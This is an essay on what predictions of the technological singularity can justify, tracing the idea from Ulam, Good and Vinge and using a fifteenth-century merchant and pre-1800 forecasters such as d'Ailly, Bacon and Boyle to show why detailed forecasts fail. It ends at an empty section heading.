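# What a prediction of the singularity can reasonably claim, and why detailed forecasts of life after it are likely to fail

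## What does a prediction of the singularity claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology, usually through intelligence greater than human, changes the world so much that human affairs as we know them end. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and computer scientists have predicted such a period since the 1950s, but they have meant different things by it. Some predict only that the change will come. Others give it a date, or describe the work, bodies and governments of any people who live after it. How much forecasters can justify depends largely on which of these predictions they are making.

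### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. They had the impression that history was approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. Ulam described the idea in one sentence, without making clear which of them had used the word, giving a date, or mentioning intelligent machines.

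A separate line of thought concerned machines more intelligent than people. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The mathematician I. J. Good developed the idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent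 machine in the twentieth century, but no one built one in that time.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had put forward his own version in the 1980s, according to Chislenko, who took part in later debates about it. It became widely known through Vinge's talk at a NASA symposium in March 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human, and that progress would then be much faster. He described four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design by whether animals live or die, whereas humans can run the test in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran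 such tests at far higher speeds would be to us roughly what we are to animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought that what came after it was unknowable.

Vinge took Ulam's sentence to be about ordinary technical progress, which he thought was not enough for a singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he expected only a glut of inventions that society would never properly absorb.

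In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Critics have sometimes dismissed the idea of a technological singularity because nothing in the real world becomes infinite. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* shows how a growth model can produce an infinity. In the growth law X′ = gX^φ, X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g and φ are positive constants. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date, but if φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. (With φ = 2 and a starting stock X₀, the date is 1/(gX₀).) The curve can be useful even if knowledge never becomes infinite, because the blow-up can mark a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world. Vinge meant something close to this. He explained in 1998 that he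 had wanted a word for the place where a smooth, simple model fails, and that he had never claimed that anything becomes infinite.

### Three schools

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people were mixing up separate ideas. He sorted the ideas into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

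The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known advocate is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is that our intuitions about change are linear. We expect about as much change as we have lived through, but technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

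Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view the "event horizon". Its core claim is that human brains have produced all our social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the present and be weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim, the unpredictability thesis, is that nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after superintelligence (a mind, or system of minds, far more capable than any human in nearly every field).

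Good's idea is the basis of the intelligence explosion school, to which Yudkowsky himself belongs. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim adds that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process surges up to superintelligence before it meets a physical limit. If each improvement sets off an average of 0.9 others, the first leads to ten improvements in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. At an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements and the rounds keep growing. Good's argument gives a reason to think that the loop exists but doesn't establish what the average is, so the core claim is much easier to defend than the strong one.

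Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. He gives the example of a forecaster who predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. If the unpredictability thesis is true, the forecaster cannot know this, because by 2099 minds whose choices no human can predict will be making the decisions about computers. If the strong version of the intelligence explosion is true, the forecast is wrong, because the curve reflects the pace of human engineers, and progress will outpace it once the engineers think at the speed of transistors. The strong versions of the unpredictability thesis and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though less sharply, and Yudkowsky does not argue this point. The claim that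 intelligence will rise very quickly until it nears physical limits is a prediction about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist, so someone who thinks that world is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently make it.

So a person who believes in "the singularity" may believe that we can forecast 2099 from a graph, or that we cannot forecast it at all. Sandberg's longer list gives nine meanings from the literature. One is the inflexion point at which progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with anything Vinge meant.

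### What Vinge kept

In 1998, Vinge had the chance to say which parts of his idea he would stand by. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology.

One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, found three separate claims in Vinge's idea. The first, verticality, is that progress will become so fast that its graph looks like a vertical line. The second, superintelligence, is that minds greater than human will exist. The third, unpredictability, is that we cannot know what comes after. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If progress became that fast and superintelligence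 arrived, but people had foreseen the result rather well, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom granted that this was a question about words, but he thought it worth settling so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

Vinge answered that vertical progress was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. In a passage that Hal Finney (1998) quotes, he wrote that people already build devices that run simulations faster than a brain can, and that the resulting speed-up would look vertical compared with the human period. He then reduced his position to two claims, that creating superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

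This is much milder than the 1993 abstract, in which he announced that the human era would shortly end. He replaced "will" with "plausible", and "less understandable" is a weaker claim than "unknowable", though he admitted that his intuition still favoured the stronger version. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) added that his two claims left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". He still liked to speculate about it, and the same message includes a ranked list of bets. A very sudden takeoff is first, and no singularity at all is second, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. He called the betting "really foolish" and kept it separate from the two claims.

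### Four things in one prediction

A prediction of the singularity can make up to four claims: that a radical change will come, when it will come, what will cause it, and what life will be like afterwards. A prediction can easily make some of these claims without the others, as the founding texts show.

| | Will a radical change come? | When? | From what cause? | What is life like afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
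| Ulam, 1958 | It appears so | No date | Ever faster technology | Familiar human affairs have ended |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | Probably before the century ends | Machines that design better machines | Human intelligence is far behind, and people need invent nothing more |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | 2005 to 2030 | Superhuman intelligence, by any of four routes | Unknowable, with some guesses, human extinction among them |
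| Vinge, 1998 | Plausibly | After a few more years of progress | Superhuman intelligence | Left open |

People who seem to disagree about the singularity as a whole often disagree about only one part of the prediction. Hanson thought this was true of his dispute with Vinge. Most people will accept that our descendants might become very strange over a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years, and Hanson complained that Vinge had given no analysis to support it.

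The difference between the columns is easier to see if we start with a plain sentence about the year 2100 and make it more specific one step at a time. Each line adds to all the lines above it.

1. The world of 2100 will be very different from ours.
2. Technology will have changed work, family and government by then more than all the inventions of the twentieth century did.
3. The cause will be machines more intelligent than any human.
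4. The first of these machines will run in the 2060s.
5. By 2100 they will do all the paid work, and governments will pay every adult an income.
6. Most people will spend that income in simulated cities, couples will marry on ten-year contracts, and English will have no native speakers under forty.

Line 6, taken with everything above it, is correct only if the whole list is true, but earlier lines can be true even if later ones are false. For example, if the machines arrive in 2045, line 4 is false, but the first three lines can still be true.

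The broad claim is that technology and social structure will change radically, without any account of what life will then be like. Line 2 is a broad claim. Line 1 is too weak to count as one, since hardly anybody expects 2100 to look like today. A detailed forecast predicts particular inventions, institutions, customs or dates in the changed world, as lines 5 and 6 do. Lines 3 and 4 are harder to classify. They concern how and when the change begins, so a forecaster can add them to the broad claim without describing life afterwards, but each is an extra claim that can be false even if the rest is true. Some advocates deliberately avoid detailed forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) begin their chapter on the intelligence explosion by declining to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story made of many probable steps can be improbable as a whole.

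The two kinds of prediction need different evidence. Someone defending line 2 can look at how often societies have changed that much before, how long the changes took, and whether anything now could prevent another. None of this requires knowing what the new inventions will be. Line 3 needs evidence that people can build such machines, and line 4 needs a measured trend and some reason to expect it to continue. Vinge, for example, based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

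Engineering alone can't settle line 5. Even if machines could do all paid work, that wouldn't determine who owns them or what the owners would agree to give everyone else. It is hard to say what evidence available now could support line 6, because trends in computer speed don't show how long people will want a marriage to last. A historian in 2100 who finds ordinary marriages and plenty of young English speakers will know that line 6 was wrong, but will need other evidence to judge line 2.

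## How would the years 1800 to 2000 have looked from the fifteenth century?

The broad claim and a detailed forecast can turn out differently. Suppose a well-informed London merchant in 1450, who reads Latin and has partners in Venice, tries to predict the year 2000. By then, Londoners travel under the city by electric train, take antibiotics and vote.

### Three dates compared

The table compares the merchant's world with those of 1800 and 2000. Some rows use English or British figures because English medieval records are unusually rich.

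| | About 1450 | About 1800 | About 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 350 to 500 million | 890 to 980 million | 6.1 billion |
| Income per head, in international dollars a year | About 1,700 (England) | About 3,300 (Britain) | World average ten times its 1820 level by 2010 |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 30 | About 30, and under 40 in every region | World average above 70 by 2020 |
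| Adults who can read | No reliable world figure | About 1 in 10 (1820) | 87% (recent figure) |
| Workers in farming | 58 to 60% (England) | About 31% (Britain) | Under 5% in rich countries |
| Speed of travel | Foot, horse or sail | Much the same | A long day between any two cities |
| Speed of messages | 1.5 to 5 km an hour | Little faster | Almost instant |
| Main energy sources | Wood, muscle, wind and water | Coal in England, mostly wood elsewhere | Oil, coal and gas, much of it turned into electricity |
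| Government | Monarchies, empires, a few city republics | Monarchies, empires, a few republics with narrow electorates | Billions of people can vote |

Historians had to infer much of the 1450 column. The population ranges come from *Estimates of historical world population*, which warns that few published estimates for early periods have margins of error. Agreement between rival estimates can also mislead when they share a source. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economist Angus Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 work by McEvedy and Jones for all his population figures before 1500. Our World in Data's *Population* (2026), a widely used long-run series, takes its figures from one database up to 1799 and from another after that, and warns that the data may jump where the two meet.

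The income figures for 1450 and 1800 are from the Maddison Project, as given in *List of regions by past GDP (PPP) per capita*. International dollars adjust for inflation and for differences in the cost of living. In the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024), the project's economists caution that no official statistics covering the whole economy exist for any period before 1900. Much of the research estimates earlier incomes from wages and the size of towns. The evidence is better for England, where historians have estimated farm output from the accounts of manors, which survive up to 1492. Broadberry (2022) describes this work in *British Economic Growth and Development* and finds that income per head stayed roughly level from 1400 to 1650. For the rise since then, the table uses Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), *GDP per capita since 1820*.

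Nobody has a direct figure for the share of workers in farming in 1450 either. *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2011) estimates that 59.8 per cent of English workers farmed in 1381, based on poll tax records, and 58.1 per cent in 1522, based on military surveys. *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) estimates that 78 per cent of men farmed in 1381, compared with about 70 per cent in the earlier paper. The two papers' estimates for men around 1800 also differ, at roughly 42 and 35 per cent.

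The early life expectancy figures are considerably uncertain, according to Our World in Data's *Life Expectancy*, but the later increase is far larger than the likely errors. Every country now has a life expectancy at least as high as the best countries had in 1800 (Roser, 2020, *Life Expectancy*). The literacy figures quoted by Human Progress are rougher than they look. Our World in Data warns that early measures often counted anyone who could sign a marriage document as literate. Researchers estimate how many people could read in fifteenth-century Europe by using the number of books per head and the price of books, according to Baselight's *Charting The "Rise Of The West"*.

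These errors are too small to hide the pattern. Between 1450 and 1800, English income per head and the world's population both roughly doubled, while life expectancy and the speed of a letter hardly changed. In the next two centuries, almost every row changed enormously. The share of English workers in farming is an exception, because it had already fallen by almost half before 1800. Coal use is another, since Shaw-Taylor reports that by the 1650s England and Wales got more energy from coal than from wood, which was true nowhere else in the world.

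Messages travelled only as fast as whoever carried them. In History Today, Joad Raymond Wren follows the news that the Ottomans had taken Negroponte, a Venetian stronghold in Greece, on 12 July 1470. The ship carrying the governor's letter was wrecked in the Adriatic, but a sailor saved the letter and got it to Venice after 19 days, at an average of 2.65 km an hour in a straight line. That speed was typical from 1400 to 1700, and better roads raised it only a little before the telegraph arrived in the nineteenth century.

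### What the merchant could have said

The merchant could have correctly predicted that in 2000 there would be a pope in Rome and the Turks would hold Constantinople (they took it in 1453, and a well-informed person might have expected that). He could also have predicted that London would be bigger, that some kingdoms would have merged or disappeared, and that people would still marry, bake bread, quarrel over wills and complain about taxes. These predictions all describe things that stayed the same or kinds of change he had already seen.

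The merchant would have understood some other statements at once, but had no reason to make them:

- Fewer than one English worker in twenty will farm, and there will be plenty of food.
- Nearly everyone will be able to read.
- Most babies will live to be seventy.
- A traveller can leave London after breakfast and have lunch in Rome.

None of this needs a new idea, and a few medieval writers did imagine flying machines. But the merchant had good reasons to reject the whole list. For example, when 58 per cent of workers farm, each farm worker feeds about 1.7 workers, including themselves. At 5 per cent, each has to feed twenty, leaving imports aside. If the merchant had learned that so few people would farm, they could reasonably have concluded that England was going to starve.

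In fact, England had less famine as the share of men who farmed fell. Shaw-Taylor places the last major famine in England and Wales in 1597–98, when about 64 per cent of men farmed. By the 1690s the share was close to 47 per cent. The weather that decade was very bad, and famine killed around a tenth of the people in Scotland and France, but nobody in England seems to have died of it. So learning one true detail about the future, and nothing else, could have made the merchant's picture of the rest less accurate.

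Other statements about 2000 needed ideas the merchant didn't have. People in 1450 knew about lightning and knew that rubbed amber attracts straw, but they had no idea that both involved electricity or that electricity could drive a train. They knew that plague spread, and some ports isolated travellers to stop it, but without microscopes nobody had seen a germ.

A mass electorate would have been less foreign to the merchant. He knew what a vote was, since Venetian nobles elected their doge and the richer landholders of the English counties chose members of Parliament. But he would not have expected servants and women to vote, or governments to regularly give up power after losing elections. This was still a long way off in 1800. According to Our World in Data, nobody had democratic rights two hundred years ago, and billions of people have them now.

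Software is the hardest of these to explain. One could start with the pegged barrels that played tunes on church bells, then describe a machine that does sums, then one that stores its instructions and can change them. One would also have to explain why people pay for the instructions separately. The merchant could probably have followed all this with a patient teacher, but to predict software, the merchant would have had to think of every step alone.

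An effect is easier to describe than its cause. A fifteenth-century merchant who had never heard of electricity could have understood the prediction "You will talk to your partner in Venice as if he were in the room." But he would probably have attributed the effect to magic, and he could not have worked out that the same discovery would also light the streets and keep food cold.

Suppose the merchant writes a page about an ordinary day in London in 2000. A clerk gets up at first light in a tall timber house and eats bread and ale. He walks to a counting-house by the river, where the ships are twice as large as those of the merchant's day. A letter from Venice has arrived after only ten days. His master's guild has grown so rich that it lends money to the king. In the evening he reads a devotional book by the light of a wax candle, because wax has become cheap.

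None of the merchant's predictions is silly. Each takes something from 1450 and makes it larger, faster or cheaper. But apart from the bread, the clerk and the river, they get nearly everything about an ordinary day in London in 2000 wrong. The merchant would have been right to add that life would probably change beyond anything a person of 1450 could imagine.

The merchant would have predicted life more accurately for a village outside Europe. In poor countries, more than two-thirds of people still work in farming, according to Our World in Data. A page about ploughing, carrying water and worrying about the harvest would have accurately described the lives of many of their families in 2000.

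### Has the singularity already happened?

Some writers have concluded from the changes since about 1800 that the singularity is behind us. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short post he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He says the nineteenth century had every feature that people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, in ways that even geniuses could not extrapolate. The change disoriented people and affected their ecology, mentality and social organisation. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with their machines. Markets and bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems that processed information, controlled people and kept expanding.

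The economic historian Brad DeLong agrees. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), he argues that for most of history nearly everyone farmed, herded, spun, wove and dug, and that in the richest cities few people now do any of these by hand. He also thinks the change is unfinished, and estimates that at least a quarter of the people alive when he wrote led lives hard to tell apart from those of their pre-industrial ancestors.

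The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson uses his mother's life to show how much one person could see change. She was born in a small town in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city. Her family went there once a year, overnight by steamboat, when the tobacco crop was sold. At home they played the piano from sheet music that Jane Austen could have read. Later she heard the tenor Enrico Caruso on a record and Franklin Roosevelt on the radio, and she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding. Two weeks before she died, her daughter called her from Thailand. Bisson says that he and his readers, by contrast, will die in the world they were born into. He thinks progress follows an S-curve that has begun to flatten, since the internet was already implicit in the telephone and the television, and the iPod in the Victrola.

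His mother's life is good evidence that a huge change can fit into one lifetime, but much weaker evidence for the flattening, which is a forecast. It is easy to say after the fact that an old invention contained a new one. The merchant's friends, for example, could have said that the wine press already contained Gutenberg's press.

These three also disagree about when the singularity happened. Shalizi says it ended in 1918, just as Bisson's curve was shooting upwards. DeLong says the industrial revolution opened up the possibilities between 1750 and 1870, and the years from 1870 to 2010 settled the patterns that later societies will probably grow into. Bisson starts the curve 500 years ago, with print and the European discovery of the Americas. By his dating, the merchant of 1450 was alive when it began, since Gutenberg was printing his Bible around the time Constantinople fell.

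The merchant might not have noticed such a shift. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, that it is "completely imperceptible" from within. He compares it to the growth of a brain. From a neuron's point of view, more neurons gather slowly and smoothly, and there is no moment when a mind arrives. Similarly, nobody 100,000 years ago could have announced that people had started talking, because nobody could see language as new until they already had it. Kelly expects the next hundred years to feel ordinary while something new develops unnoticed.

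Kelly also argues that if growth is exponential, the curve looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge whatever year the graph stops. With growth at rate g, the height s years before the end is e^(−gs) times the final height. At 2 per cent a year, the height a century before the end is about 14 per cent of the final height, whether the graph ends in 1800 or 2000. Someone who drew the graph in 1800 would therefore also have thought that the explosion was about to happen.

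This argument works against anyone who finds a singularity by looking at the steep end of an exponential curve. It doesn't work against the faster-than-exponential growth in Sandberg's model, because that curve goes to infinity at the same date no matter when someone draws it. Income per head did not follow a single exponential either. Broadberry puts its growth in England from 1086 to 1700 at 0.13 per cent a year, while a tenfold rise in the world average between 1820 and 2010 works out at about 1.2 per cent a year.

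People in the nineteenth century knew that their world was changing fast, so the claim that nobody inside the shift can see it is too strong for the industrial revolution. Bisson's phrase "all that was solid has melted into air" echoes a line that Marx and Engels wrote in 1848, while industrialization was under way. But most people at the time could not tell what their world was changing into, and Kelly's argument is more convincing if it means only that. He says that the speeding up will be visible and will hide the real change, which is in "the rules of the game".

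A writer at The New Atlantis liked Shalizi's post but thought that the singularity believers hope for could not happen without our noticing, or leave people arguing about whether it had happened. "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all", the writer says (an eschaton is the final event of history). A reader added Vinge's remark that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity.

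Both replies are fair as readings of Vinge. Shalizi says that his markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way we experience intelligence, so the cause that Vinge cared about most is missing. But they don't affect the broad claim, which requires neither superhuman minds nor a sudden change. Technology and social structure did change radically between 1800 and 2000, and if the merchant had slept from 1450 to 2000 and woken up in London, the change would have been obvious.

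### How far does the analogy go?

The change took about two centuries, so most people, unlike the sleeping merchant, could learn about the new world a piece at a time. Bisson's mother encountered the record player, the telephone, the radio and the aeroplane one after another. Vinge expected a change of comparable size within a few years, or much less. People living through that would be in a position closer to the merchant's.

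Humans also made all the changes between 1800 and 2000. The engineers, voters and customers of 2000 had the same bodies as people in 1450 and wanted many of the same things, which is why the merchant's guesses about bread, marriage and wills were safe. If minds very different from ours make the next big change, that kind of guess may fail too. The analogy therefore understates how hard it is to describe life after superintelligence. On the other hand, the merchant was looking 550 years ahead, while singularity forecasts usually cover a few decades, so a modern forecaster at least knows more about the starting point.

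A more serious problem is that the merchant had hardly any grounds for the broad claim at the bottom of the page. English income per head had risen by about 40 per cent between 1348 and 1400 on the Maddison Project's figures, but only because the Black Death killed people faster than output fell. A merchant who knew that history could reasonably have predicted more plagues. Gunpowder, mechanical clocks and spectacles were fairly recent, so there was some evidence that people could invent important things, but very little that inventions would one day take most people out of farming. DeLong says that before 1800 the economy changed little over a century, and that one needs a span of perhaps 500 years to see a change. So the claim would have been true in 1450, but the merchant would have been guessing.

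An English monk who made the same guess in the year 1000, that technology and social structure would change radically by 1200, would have been mostly wrong. The Norman Conquest replaced most of the ruling class and towns grew, but the great majority of people went on farming with much the same tools. Broadberry compares England in 1086, the year of William the Conqueror's survey, with England in 1270. Total money income rose by a factor of 8.2, but population rose by a factor of 2.55 and prices by 3.21, which multiply to about 8.2, so the average person was hardly any richer. The price figure is shaky because it assumes that there was no inflation before 1166.

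We chose the merchant because we know what happened later. For a fairer test, suppose that at the start of every century from 1000 BC to AD 1800, someone had predicted a radical change in technology and society within the next two hundred years. If economic life began to change radically around 1750, as DeLong holds, only three of these 29 predictions, those made in 1600, 1700 and 1800, could have been right. The count is debatable, since new religions and empires also transformed societies, sometimes quickly. But the prediction would have been wrong for most of recorded history.

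Unlike the merchant, someone who makes the broad claim today has an example of such a change to learn from, though only one. We know that an economy's output per person can grow tenfold in under two centuries, and economists have built models of long-run growth to ask whether growth could speed up again.

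## What did people before 1800 predict about the centuries ahead?

Some people before 1800 wrote about the distant future. Some described machines, others described governments and customs, and a few named a year for a great upheaval. Their accuracy is hard to score because many of them were writing satire or research plans rather than forecasts, and one thought that most of the machines he described already existed.

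### Two cardinals and the end of the world

In 1414, the French cardinal Pierre d'Ailly finished an astrological history of the world, from the Creation to the Last Judgment. The Church had been split between rival popes since 1378, and many people took this Great Schism as a sign that the end of the world was near. D'Ailly tried to work out the date from the movements of Jupiter and Saturn.

In the University of Rochester's *The Jupiter and Saturn conjunction, through medieval and Renaissance eyes*, the historian Laura Smoller explains the theory, which Europeans had learned from Arabic astrologers. Jupiter and Saturn meet in the sky about every 20 years. About twelve meetings in a row fall within one group of three zodiac signs, and after some 240 years the meetings move to the next group. They pass through all four groups and return to the first after about 960 years. Astrologers expected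 each move to a new group to change kingdoms and religions, and the return to the first group to have the greatest effects.

Smoller says that in 1414 d'Ailly predicted that Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ whom Christians expected before the end of the world, would arrive in 1789. The French Revolution began that year, and within five years the revolutionaries had abolished noble titles, taken the Church's land and executed the king.

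Juste, in *Pierre d'Ailly, Vigintiloquium de concordia astronomice veritatis cum theologia*, reports that d'Ailly dated the Last Judgment itself to 1789. A bookseller's description on Livre Rare Book quotes him as expecting a year of "great and astonishing changes", though a sales description is weak evidence for his exact words. The detailed forecast failed, since neither Antichrist nor the Last Judgment came in 1789. But if d'Ailly also predicted great changes without saying what they would be, that vaguer prediction came true.

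D'Ailly's reasoning was still worthless, because almost any important event will follow a conjunction that could be said to have announced it. He first placed one of the greatest conjunctions two years before Noah's Flood, but later had to admit that most astrologers put it 279 years before. Astrologers could explain such gaps by saying that rarer conjunctions act more slowly, so that the greatest could take effect at any time in the next 960 years. D'Ailly thought that a conjunction in 36 BC had announced the birth of Muhammad, more than five centuries later. Other astrologers changed the dates of events instead, altering Martin Luther's date of birth to match a conjunction in 1484.

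D'Ailly also had a reason to want a late date. According to Eamon, in *Astrology and Prophecy in the Renaissance*, he worried that talk of the end was widening the split in the Church, and a date in 1789 left time to heal it. He qualified the date with "if the world shall last that long". North (1995), in *History, Prophecy, and the Stars*, a review of Smoller's book on d'Ailly, says that d'Ailly also turned to astrology to suppress his own fears. Christopher Columbus read d'Ailly's works in a 1483 printing but still sailed believing that the end of time was close.

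Astrologers named many other years. Eamon counts more than 160 works by 56 authors on a second Flood that astrologers expected in 1524. A senior judge in Toulouse built an ark on a mountaintop. Heavy rain fell in parts of Italy, but other parts of Europe stayed dry. Astrologers then predicted the end of the world for 1588. If one year in ten brings an upheaval large enough to count as a success, and astrologers pick twenty years at random, the chance that at least one of those years brings such an upheaval is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

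Leonhard Reinmann, one of those who predicted the 1524 flood, used the same planetary conjunction to predict a general uprising of peasants. The flood did not happen, but the German Peasants' War broke out that year.

Nicholas of Cusa, a German cardinal, philosopher and mathematician, tried a different method in 1452. *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 2*, an Adventist history of how Christians have interpreted prophecy, translates long extracts from his conjecture on the last days. Cusa matched each year of Christ's life with fifty years in the life of the Church. Christ rose from the dead in about his thirty-fourth year, and 34 times 50 is 1,700, so Cusa expected the Church to rise in glory between 1700 and 1734, after Antichrist had almost destroyed it. He also read the 2,300 days of a vision in the Book of Daniel as years and counted them from 559 BC, which gave a date in the early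 1740s that he thought agreed well enough with the first.

Cusa was more careful than most. He said that nearly everyone who had calculated such dates had been wrong, and he left the date of the Last Judgment open. Still, nothing like his forecast happened. His reasoning was no worse than d'Ailly's, and people quote d'Ailly today instead of Cusa only because of the dates the two cardinals chose.

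Like the merchant, d'Ailly could be right about a great change without having a good reason to expect one. We can't tell from his success whether astrology works, and it doesn't mean that a reader in 1414 had good reason to believe him.

### Flying machines and a list of wishes

*In the Cloud*, a translated extract from the English friar Roger Bacon's letter on nature, art and magic, describes ships that one man can steer and that go faster than a ship full of rowers, cars that move at enormous speed without animals, and equipment for walking on the seabed. It also describes a flying machine in which a man turns a crank to make artificial wings beat like a bird's. Editors often date the letter to about 1260, but the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates it to the 1270s.

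Bacon claims that these devices "have been made in antiquity and in our own time", although the passage is easy to read as a prediction because each description begins with "It is possible". He says he knows them all except the flying machine, which he has not seen, but he knows a wise man who has worked out its design. He also believed that Alexander the Great had explored the sea floor. Bacon wanted to show that such wonders need no magic. He was right that people could fly and travel without animals by natural means, but he did not say that this would change anyone's life.

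Later readers credited Bacon with predicting more than he did. A Victorian magazine article, available on Dickens Journals Online, says the ship he described is a steamer and his car is "clearly" the steam locomotive. But even in the translation the article uses, the ship has oars, and Bacon doesn't mention steam or any fuel.

Francis Bacon, the philosopher and statesman, set *New Atlantis*, published in 1627, a year after his death, on a fictional island rather than in the future. The researchers at its college, Salomon's House, have "some degrees of flying", boats that go under water and pipes that carry sound over long distances. Bacon also foresaw something recognisable as a research institute, since the college's 36 members divide the work. Twelve travel abroad to collect books and experiments, while others try new experiments, look for practical uses or draw general laws from the results.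 The rest of the island would have seemed less strange to a reader in 1627. It has a king, and families hold a feast for any father with thirty living descendants.

Bacon's predictions succeeded partly because of his own influence. Members of the Royal Society, a scientific society founded in London in 1660, took his programme as a model. One of its founders, the chemist Robert Boyle, listed 24 things he hoped science would achieve. Nautilus dates the list to the 1660s, and the Royal Society (2010) has published it in full.

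| Result so far | Boyle's wishes |
|---|---|
| Achieved: 10 | Longer life; flying; staying under water; faster growth from seed; turning one metal into another; parabolic and hyperbolic lenses; light, hard armour; finding longitude; drugs for pain, sleep and the mind; varnish that gives off scent when rubbed |
| Achieved in part, or only on a generous reading: 12 | Signs of youth, such as new teeth and hair colour; curing wounds at a distance; curing diseases at a distance or by "transplantation"; malleable glass; changing species; a universal solvent and other solvents; pendulums at sea and in watches; a ship that sails in all winds and cannot sink; less need for sleep; pleasing dreams; great strength; perpetual light |
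| Not achieved: 2 | Gigantic size; living like a fish through training alone |

Of Boyle's 24 wishes, 10 have come true on a strict reading and 22 on a generous one. *A wishlist of scientific breakthroughs by Robert Boyle* takes the generous view, that people have achieved almost everything on the list "in some fashion". But several items in the middle row match Boyle's words better than his meaning. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, but in Boyle's time, curing a wound at a distance could mean putting ointment on the weapon that had caused it. "Transplantation" meant passing a disease to another living thing, so modern organ transplants don't fulfil that wish. Engines let ships travel in any wind, but nobody has built the unsinkable ship that Boyle also wanted.

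The first row also needs qualifying. Physicists can turn other metals into gold, but doing so costs far more than the gold is worth. Life expectancy rose largely because fewer children die, while an old man who wished for longer life may have been hoping for old people to live longer.

Ten out of 24 is still impressive for wishes that included flying and changing one metal into another. But Boyle gave no dates, and according to the Royal Society (2018), he copied much of the list from one that Francis Bacon had published, so the two lists are not independent. Boyle's list also leaves out engines for heavy work and faster ways to send messages. He hoped for longer lives but did not mention what a society with many more old people would need.

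The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens came closer to predicting the industrial age in 1673. In his design for an engine, a little gunpowder explodes at the bottom of a cylinder and drives most of the air out through valves. The remaining gas cools and its pressure drops, so the air outside pushes a piston down, which lifts a weight by a rope. Huygens thought such engines could raise building stones, pump water and drive mills. He also saw that a powerful, light engine might make possible new vehicles on land and water, and perhaps even in the air. He was right that aircraft would depend on light engines, although the Wright brothers' 1903 engine burned petrol rather than gunpowder.

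But apart from the new vehicles, he mostly described work that people and animals already did. He did not ask what would happen to a country when engines did most of it. Over a century later, when steam was already pumping water out of mines, the English physician and poet Erasmus Darwin made a similar forecast, also mainly about transport, in *The Botanic Garden* (1791). He predicted that steam would soon pull barges, drive fast carriages and carry flying chariots over frightened armies. Steamboats and railways followed within about forty years.

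### Kings of the twentieth century

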